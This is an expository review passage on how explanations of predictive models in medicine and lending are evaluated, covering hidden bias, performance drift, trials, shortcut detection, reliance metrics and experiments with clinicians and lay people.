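Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than two years of credit history. The rule is completely interpretable, and every refused applicant gets a letter giving the true reason. Ninety per cent of applicants would repay, both among long-term residents and among people who recently moved to the country.

| | Long-term residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
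| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Would repay | 900 | 180 |
| Would repay, but refused | 45 (5%) | 72 (40%) |
| Would default, but accepted | 50 of 100 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Reliable borrowers are eight times as likely to be refused if they have recently arrived. None of the 117 people wrongly refused could discover this from their refusal letters, because a short credit history sounds like an ordinary, reasonable explanation. Someone who read the whole rule couldn't discover it either without knowing how many reliable people in each group have short histories.

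A lender can find out by counting errors separately for each group. To do so, it must know who belongs to which group, which it may not record, and decide which errors to compare. If it looked only at defaults among the people it accepted, it would find a rate of 5.5% for long-term residents and 3.6% for recent arrivals. The lower rate is a sign that the rule is too strict with recent arrivals, but the lender might conclude that they were doing well under it. To measure wrongful refusals directly, it would have to lend to some of the people it normally refuses.

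Medical models can produce similar gaps when they rely on a misleading cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that patients who lack the cue are often scarce in the training data. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it, it will do worst for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

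Giving people more information about each case can make a discriminatory model harder to recognise. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It was right for 93.7% of candidates, compared with 94.8% for a model that predicts everyone will pass. Their 83 participants each judged eight candidates and could see the model's predictions. Some saw only the candidate's profile and basic facts about the model's origin, while others also saw accuracy figures, charts and similar past candidates. All of this information was correct. Participants shown the most information followed the model in 89% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75% for the others.

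The display did not show that the model used only race and sex, so this is not a test of faithful explanations. A faithful explanation would have made that clear at once. The lender's rule is harder to catch because its stated reason is both faithful and respectable.

### Declining performance

A validation shows how a model performed in the past. A fixed model's weights, and therefore its explanations, stay the same while the patients, scanners and treatments change. To find out whether performance has declined, a hospital has to keep recording outcomes and comparing them with the model's output for as long as it uses the model.

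Small hospitals will find it difficult to tell when a model's performance has dropped. If a sepsis model's detection rate fell from 60% to 45%, a hospital with 100 cases a quarter would see detected cases drop from about 60 to 45, which is just large enough to be unlikely by chance. At a hospital with 20 cases a quarter, the drop from about 12 to 9 would look like ordinary variation, and staff might need more than a year of data to be confident that the model had become worse.

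Using the model also changes the records. If a doctor responds to a warning with early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital will record a false alarm, even though the warning may have helped prevent the illness. As with asthma, the outcome reflects the care as well as the patient's original risk, so a model can appear to get worse because staff are acting on its warnings.

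Some signals are available before outcomes are, such as a change in the patients' average age or in the model's scores. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps also shift when a model moves to another hospital, but the direction varied with the finding and the type of network. A shift could therefore prompt an investigation, but it would not show whether the model had become less reliable. The researchers recommend basing monitoring on the model's confidence instead. In their data, however, confidence only modestly distinguished correct positive findings from wrong ones (AUCs of roughly 0.61 to 0.69), so it cannot replace checking outcomes.

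### Benefit to patients

An accurate warning does not help if the doctor already knows about the problem, if it comes too late, or if she has stopped reading warnings because most are false. In the English chest X-ray trial, for example, moving suspicious images up the queue did not speed up diagnosis.

A randomised trial can establish whether software helps, because it compares patients whose clinicians have the software with similar patients whose clinicians don't. It also avoids the problem with the pneumonia records, since it measures what happens when people act on the predictions.

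Trials are expensive mainly because most benefits are small. Suppose 20% of sepsis patients die and a warning system would reduce that to 18%. A trial would need about 6,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At the Michigan study's case rate, one health system would take about four years to reach the total of 12,000, and by then the supplier might have replaced the model. Assigning the software by ward, so that the same doctor doesn't treat patients with and without it, would usually require even more patients.

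| Check | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Local records with known outcomes | Analysts' time, but no change to anyone's care | Patterns that depend on existing treatment, such as the asthma rule |
| Comparison of groups | The same records, plus each person's group and enough cases in the smallest one | Collecting sensitive data | Unfairness in the recorded outcomes themselves |
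| Monitoring | New outcomes for as long as the model is in use | Permanent staff | A slow decline where cases are few |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes for patients with and without the software | Thousands of patients and often years | Changes after the trial ends |

A hospital can do the first two with past records before the software affects any patients, so it has little excuse for skipping them. It would be unreasonable to expect every hospital to run its own trial, but the supplier or a group of hospitals could run one.

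### Cues that nobody suspects

Explanations might still improve these checks if they could reveal a hidden fault. Rudin mentions a network that learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, and claims that its developers could not have missed this with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a similar claim about post-hoc explanations.

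The researchers built models with known faults. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag. For other models, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue. They counted a model as faulty if adding its cue to other X-rays changed more than 85% of its predictions to the pre-puberty group, and as sound if every cue changed fewer than 10%. They repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

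They then scored how similar each heat map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, so a developer who suspected the tag could confirm that it was the problem. But the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they too tended to highlight the tag, even though that model ignored it.

Someone who doesn't suspect that a model relies on the tag may only look at X-rays without it. On these X-rays, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and sound models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer with only one model would have no sound model to compare it with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. All the methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

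Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
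| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores moved people from recommending the faulty model to being undecided. That is some protection, but undecided reviewers would probably not get a medical device withdrawn. Only the concept scores led warned participants to reject the model, and concept scores require the user to name the suspicious concept in advance. In the COVID-19 investigation, too, the team already suspected that the networks were recognising the source of the images.

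*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. The two papers can both be right, since software might detect differences between explanations from faulty and sound models that a person looking at one map would miss.

Later work has looked for better ways to find shortcuts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that search large numbers of explanations for unusual ones, which an expert then examines. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that finding shortcuts from heat maps requires extensive expert review, and instead uses synthetic changes to chest X-rays to test what a model responds to. *Mask of truth* (2024) covers parts of an image and checks whether the network can still classify it. If it can diagnose lung disease with the lungs hidden, it must be using something else. This test requires neither a heat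 map nor a guess about what the network is using, but a clinician at the bedside can't run it.

### Validation before explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Boris Babic, Alex John London and their co-authors have argued, in separate papers, that medicine should require validation of a model before asking for explanations. Medicine already treats drugs this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good reason to think it was effective. On this view, a hospital that wants to protect patients should ask for evidence that a model performs well, and an explanation is a poor substitute for that evidence.

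Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, summarise the case against them. Babic and his co-authors call such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output without giving real understanding of it. Ghassemi and her colleagues add that knowing how a model reached an output is no reason to accept it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that this is true of all explanations, however faithful. They are right, but the objection then also applies to Rudin's rule lists. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want experts to test a system's outputs instead of explaining them.

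The comparison with drugs is sound as a point about evidence, but models differ from drugs in two ways. First, an aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital and acts on much the same biology, whereas Epic's fixed formula performed well in some hospitals and no better than chance in others. One good study is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug. Second, drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, while most validations of models only compare predictions with old records. The pneumonia networks would have passed such a validation. A trial would have exposed the asthma rule, but only by sending asthma patients home. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to prefer a readable model, and to have doctors read it before the trial begins.

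A common reply is that a doctor can't judge an individual case from an average. After an alert from Epic's first model, a Michigan doctor could know that about 12% of such alerts were right without knowing whether this one was. An explanation might help if she had information that the model lacked. If it showed that a fast heart rate had caused the alert, and she knew that the patient was having a panic attack, she could discount the alert. Validating the model on narrower groups also helps, but a hospital soon runs out of similar patients. The reply is reasonable if the explanation is faithful and the doctor does better with it than without it, but only a test on doctors can establish whether they do better.

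The other reply, from Raghupathi's *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (2026), is that clinicians are professionally and legally accountable for their decisions, so a surgeon cannot ethically perform an operation that software recommended without understanding why this patient needs it. Patients also cannot give informed consent if nobody can tell them how the software affected their care. Raghupathi would therefore require full explanations for high-stakes clinical reasoning and rely mainly on validation and monitoring for tasks such as scheduling.

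The surgeon needs a medical reason to operate, but she can find one without the software by examining the patient and ordering another scan. Hatherley and colleagues suggest supporting post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover who built the system, how they tried to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them, along with evidence of the system's reliability. For many patients, that evidence would be the most useful part. A doctor who says "the software flagged your heart rate and your age" has given a reason for the alert. If she says that about one in eight people with this alert turn out to have sepsis, the patient can weigh that against the discomfort of more tests.

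## How explanations are evaluated with clinicians and other non-experts

A doctor may discount a sepsis alert because its explanation shows a fast heart rate, and this may be the right decision for some patients but not others. To find out whether explanations help her overall, researchers have to compare her decisions with and without them, including in cases where the software is wrong. Most use an easier test, such as a computed score or a questionnaire, and hope that the results also apply to decisions.

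### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

The cheapest level of evaluation involves no people. Researchers pick a property that good explanations should have and compute a score for it. They might delete the top-ranked factors and see whether the output changes, randomise a network's weights, or count the rules in a rule list. These tests can reveal that an explanation doesn't depend on the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that they are hard to design for feature attributions. No computed score can show that anyone understands the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these scores are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the property matters. For example, researchers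 should check that people cope better with five rules than with fifty before they reward short rule lists.

At the middle level, people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation, or saying what change to the input would change the output. Lay people can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit hundreds of them cheaply and control details such as time pressure. The results show what people can learn from an explanation when they study it, but not what a doctor who has her own opinion of the patient will do with it during a shift.

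At the top level, the software's intended users do the job it is meant to support, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people, since a short note from a colleague might work just as well. They also include at this level tests in which an expert does a shortened version of the job. For example, a doctor might read old scans, although her decisions would not affect any patients.

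The cheap tests would be good enough if their results predicted those of the expensive ones. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and people's measured performance in the cells. They acknowledged that filling it would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

### Ratings, predictions and test questions

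Researchers most often use questionnaires that collect people's opinions. On a trust scale, a nurse might rate from 1 to 5 how strongly she agrees that she trusts the software, and on a satisfaction scale she might report whether the explanation was clear. These questionnaires are quick to complete, and they can help a hospital predict whether its staff will ignore a confusing display. But the answers don't show whether the software is trustworthy.

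Self-reports are also weak predictors of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's self-reported reliance on a system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, so a designer who wanted higher reliance scores might be tempted to leave the evidence out.

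Asking people to predict the model's output tests whether they have learned how it behaves. A doctor can pass this test without being able to tell when the model is wrong. If she knows that it labels every portable X-ray "pneumonia", she can predict its output for those X-rays, but she still has to work out which of the patients have pneumonia.

Comprehension tests use questions with right answers, such as whether the score would rise if the patient were ten years older. They can reveal misunderstandings that readers don't know they have. But like prediction tasks, they make people study an explanation they might skip at work.

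Diagnostic accuracy, the share of patients whom the doctor diagnoses correctly, is closer to what a hospital cares about. But if the software is right about 90% of patients, a doctor who always follows its advice will be 90% accurate and never catch its errors. An explanation that merely made her follow the advice more often could improve her accuracy.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have to look at responses to right and wrong advice separately to tell whether people are judging the advice or simply following it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that did this. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, saw the software's advice, and then made a final decision.

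Suppose a doctor does this for 100 patients, and the software is correct for 80 of them. The patient numbers below are invented, and the labels are the traditional ones Raees and Papangelis describe.

| Doctor's first decision | Software's advice | Doctor's final decision | Patients | Traditional label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance |
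| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance |

Her overall accuracy rises from 72% alone to 82% with the software, but it falls among the 20 patients for whom the advice was wrong. She was right about 12 of them before seeing the advice and 8 afterwards, so her correct override rate is 8 in 20, or 40%.

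The traditional labels ignore her first decision, so they give her credit for the 60 patients about whom she and the software agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that count only disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of her wrong first decisions that she corrects when the advice is right. Here it is 14 in 20, or 70%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of her right first decisions that she keeps when the advice is wrong. Here it is 7 in 12, or 58%.

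These two measures better show whether she can judge between her own opinion and the software's. They leave out the eight patients she and the software both got wrong at first, although an explanation that exposed a shared mistake would be especially valuable. The correct override rate includes those patients. Another approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, labels all eight rows as beneficial or detrimental, but only two of the 22 experiments used it.

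Researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately because an explanation can improve people's decisions in one case and worsen them in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature scores, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. One would expect both results if the examples simply made people more willing to agree with the AI.

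A combined score can hide whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Given the margin of error, the rate with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to about 44%, so explanations may have lowered or raised it. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance in earlier experiments either.

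### When ratings and proxy tasks mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether proxy tasks and subjective measures would lead a designer to choose the right explanation. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated program's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The program was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

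In the proxy task (a stand-in for the real one), 183 people predicted what the program would decide. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content of meals themselves. Sixty-five of them saw the program's advice with explanations. Half of the explanations showed similar meals and half listed ingredients. The other participants saw advice alone or no advice.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
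|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two possible answers, so the last row is the rate at which people correctly overrode wrong advice. A designer who relied on trust ratings from the real task would have chosen the ingredient list, which left people accepting more than half of the wrong advice. Ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the better explanation, but they did not predict which one people would trust when making real decisions. People predicted the program's answers correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so that measure could not show which was better.

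Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People who predict the program's decision have to study the explanation, so they prefer the one that is easier to read. People judging meals can skip the explanation, and may have found the ingredient list too demanding and accepted the advice, while also taking the list as a sign that the program was competent. The experiment didn't test this directly.

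Interviews by Buçinca and colleagues support this a little. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skipped. Asking people to decide before they see the advice can have a similar effect, and Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people performed best when they had to decide first. Explanations may therefore look safer in such an experiment than they would be in a hospital where the advice appears straight away.

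The differences in trust were only about a quarter of a point or less, and judging photographs of food is very different from making medical decisions. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The experiments show that people sometimes prefer the worse explanation, and that a designer who has only ratings cannot tell when they do.

### What researchers have tested on clinicians

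The fullest account of this research in medical imaging is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026). They searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 tested attribution methods, mostly heat maps. The next table covers studies that explicitly measured an outcome, for example with a rating scale or an accuracy test.

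| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference among methods | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The safety row covers studies of whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong output. Only six of the 51 studies tested this explicitly, and two of those found a benefit. Both used explanations designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives.

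Explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 studies. The review counts this as positive whether or not the software deserved the trust. An explanation that made a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis would therefore count as a success for trust but a failure for safety.

The results for diagnostic decisions also overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of the improvement came from the software's predictions. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% without software to 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. Their accuracy was 87.7% with predictions alone, and the further gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

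Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and 33 had 10 or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies, about 60%, as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. This is partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The review describes even the largest sample, of 118 people, as non-experts.

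The studies also tended to collect only opinions. In 21 of them, researchers asked a few specialists to inspect the explanations or gave clinicians a questionnaire, without measuring whether anyone's diagnosis changed. Clinicians' opinions of their own understanding aren't reliable. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the software's output. Only four studies took place during real or nearly real patient care. None followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust the software, and the review found almost nothing on what happened to patients.

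The review can't establish how large any effect is because the studies were too different to combine. Instead, it counts how many studies reached each conclusion, so a study of five doctors counts as much as one of 50. The six safety studies included only 86 clinicians in total. That is too few to conclude that explanations generally make clinicians less safe, but also a poor basis for treating explanations as a safeguard.

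### Why ratings reward plausible explanations

Researchers are still asking clinicians which explanations they like. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five realistic cases that a model had identified as high-risk. For each case, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule, and rated each from −2 to 2. They agreed most strongly that the attribution increased their trust (0.54 on average, against 0.37 for the counterfactual and 0.30 for the rule), and it also scored highest for understanding. The researchers recommend that hospitals use attributions as their main kind of explanation.

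This is useful evidence about what clinicians will read, but it is little evidence about whether attributions would protect patients. An expert had checked that all five cases looked high-risk, so the clinicians had no obviously false alarm to reject. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests of whether users could work out a model's behaviour, and the clinicians had no way to notice a problem like that.

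Brown and colleagues measured one kind of behaviour by asking clinicians to rank the five most important signs of danger before and after each explanation. Attributions led to the most changes, but the researchers didn't score whether the new rankings were better than the old ones. The attribution display also included every factor from the other two explanations, which may have given it an advantage.

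For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses. The researchers showed them alerts for patients at risk of deteriorating, with explanations from two methods that disagreed. Twelve of the 14 said in some form that they trusted the software more when it agreed with their own reasoning. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". The disagreement between the methods did not trouble the clinicians much, provided the prediction was accurate.

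That attitude is sensible if a clinician treats the alert as a reason to examine the patient. But the researchers had chosen only cases in which the prediction was correct, which a clinician at the bedside cannot yet know. They also treated an explanation as better if its top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm. This checks the explanation against what happened to the patient, but the model may have based its prediction on something else.

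A clinician can check an explanation against her medical knowledge but not against what the model did, so her rating mainly measures how plausible the explanation seems. Räz and colleagues note that some imaging studies check plausibility by asking radiologists for feedback. Clinicians may rely on intuition, as researchers and practitioners did when choosing between conflicting explanations, and reject a faithful explanation because the model has learned something absurd.

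For the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, a faithful explanation would show that asthma had lowered the patient's predicted risk, and many doctors would rate it poorly because it seemed like nonsense. An unfaithful explanation that left out asthma and listed the patient's age and normal blood pressure would get better ratings. These ratings would be useful if they led the developer to conclude that the model was faulty. But if the developer used them to choose between explanation methods, he would pick the one that hid the fault.

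### How large an adequate trial would be

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations raise the correct override rate from 40% to 50%. The starting figure is close to the one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The hospital randomly assigns clinicians to use the software with or without explanations. The number of wrong-advice decisions it needs in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

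Here p₁ and p₂ are the override rates, 0.4 and 0.5. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 decisions with wrong advice in each group. If the advice is wrong in one case in five, each group must make about 1,900 decisions in total. Detecting a rise from 40% to only 45% would take about four times as many.

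The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but a sceptical doctor tends to reject wrong advice repeatedly. The hospital therefore learns less from ten of her decisions than from one decision by each of ten doctors. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice decisions per clinician and ρ measures how similar one clinician's decisions are to each other. The table assumes 50 cases per clinician and a ρ of 0.1, which is a guess.

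| Share of advice that is wrong | Decisions per group, uncorrected | Clinicians per group, uncorrected | Clinicians per group, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 7,700 | 154 | 177 |
| 1 in 5 | 1,925 | 39 | 74 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 16 | 53 |

The hospital could save money by including more wrong advice, but clinicians would soon notice that the software was wrong half the time and trust it less than they would a real product. The hospital should also use many different cases in which the advice is wrong, because if everyone judges the same ten, the result may depend on something peculiar to those patients.

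If the advice is wrong in one case in five, the hospital needs about 148 clinicians, compared with the median of 10 in the imaging review. Ten clinicians in two groups of five, judging 50 cases each, would make 50 wrong-advice decisions per group. If explanations raised the override rate from 40% to 50%, this study would have about a 17% chance of detecting it, even before the correction. Having all ten clinicians work both with and without explanations would help, because each could be compared with herself. But that would give 100 wrong-advice decisions in each condition, and by the same formula the override rate would have to rise from 40% to about 59% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. So even if a study of this size finds no effect on safety, explanations may still have a useful benefit or cause serious harm.

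Experiments with lay people often have enough participants. The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review averaged about 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and about half listed this as a limitation.

The trial also has to measure how often clinicians decide correctly when the advice is right. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and explanations raise the override rate on those 20 by 10 percentage points. That produces two more correct decisions. If the explanations also led clinicians to reject right advice, lowering correct decisions on the other 80 cases by 2.5 points, the gain would be canceled. The hospital might still use the explanations if the errors they prevented were more dangerous than the ones they caused.

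A trial like this is much cheaper than one that measures deaths. If each case takes two minutes, 148 clinicians judging 50 cases each would spend about 250 hours in total. They could judge old scans or records with known outcomes. Few hospitals could find 148 suitable clinicians on their own, but a company selling the same software to hundreds of hospitals could recruit a few from each.

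## Experiments with lay readers

Recruiting 148 clinicians for a trial is hard, but researchers can recruit a thousand members of the public online for a few dollars each. Much of the evidence that explanations make people accept advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, comes from experiments on people recruited this way.

### House prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on estimating the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, one of the most readable kinds of model. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Some versions used two factors and others eight, but all of them gave the same rounded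 prediction for almost every flat, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the screen presented the model.

People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-factor black box. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

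The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people correct the overpriced flat less when they saw the formula? |
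|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a message that the flat was unusual | Yes without the message, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat. The fourth experiment supports this, because the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had already looked closely at each flat before they saw the model.

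These experiments tested one simple model, and the researchers invented the three-bathroom flat, so it has no true price. Still, the result complicates the case for interpretable models. As with the asthma rule, people looking for faults in a readable model found one, since the researchers could tell from the formula that the model would overprice this flat, but people who were pricing one flat after another did worse when they could see the same formula.

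### Comparing people with the software alone

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations. The software in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. The table shows three of the paper's examples, including the experiment on photographs of meals.

| Task | People alone | Software alone | People with software that explained its advice |
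|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Guessing someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In all three cases the people improved, but the software alone would have done better. When software is this much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more advice will raise their accuracy.

In their own experiments, with 1,626 people, Bansal and colleagues therefore used questions that the software and an average person answered about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Accepting all of the software's answers would no longer improve people's accuracy, so they could beat the software only by catching some of its mistakes.

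People helped by the software were more accurate than the software alone on all three tasks. But those who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the software's answer and how confident it was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the software was right and lowered it when the software was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people suggests one way explanations can lead readers to accept a wrong answer. The software classified beer reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported its answer. If it wrongly called a review positive, a reader could stop at the highlighted praise and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting the words for both answers weakened this effect. In the main experiments, Bansal and colleagues therefore tried highlighting both only when the software's confidence was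 low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments to compare people using software with whichever did better alone, the people or the software. People using software did worse by 0.23 (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39) in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They tended to do better than the best alone where people were better than the software, and worse where the software was better.

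According to Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, that analysis found no significant effect of explanations on combined performance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, mostly with newer experiments. Across 420 papers, people with software did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the software alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than either the people alone or the software alone, whichever was better. Language models searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

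In one of the new results, people improved more over working alone in experiments where the software explained its output (p = 0.002). But the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Even if the association is real, people can do better than they would alone just by accepting more advice from software that outperforms them.

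### How accuracy can rise without better protection

In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable or too high. All of them had bought or evaluated a used car before. Each saw 16 advertisements with advice from a language model, which was correct for 12 of them according to answers set by three car experts. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation.

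The paper reports that explanations increased "appropriate reliance", but it counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is correct. With only two possible answers, that is the same as accuracy. It also reports two narrower measures: correct adherence, which is the share of right advice that people accepted, and the correct override rate. Accuracy combines the two:

accuracy = p × adherence + (1 − p) × override rate,

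where p is the share of advice that is right.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Accepting all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy if 75% of advice is right, as in the experiment | 62.4% | 65.4% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 80% of advice is right | 63.9% | 67.2% | 80% |

If 80% of the advice is right, for example, accuracy with explanations is 0.8 × 74.6 + 0.2 × 37.7, or 67.2%. That is 3.3 points higher than without explanations, although people rejected slightly less of the wrong advice. The drop in rejections was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. If both rates stayed the same, explanations would raise accuracy whenever more than about a third of the advice was right.

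As the last column shows, somebody who accepted everything would have been more accurate than either group.

The results do not show that explanations made people more willing to accept right advice in particular. Only the increase in acceptance of right advice was significant, but participants saw three times as much right advice as wrong advice, which made a change in its acceptance easier to detect. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two changes when they compared them directly.

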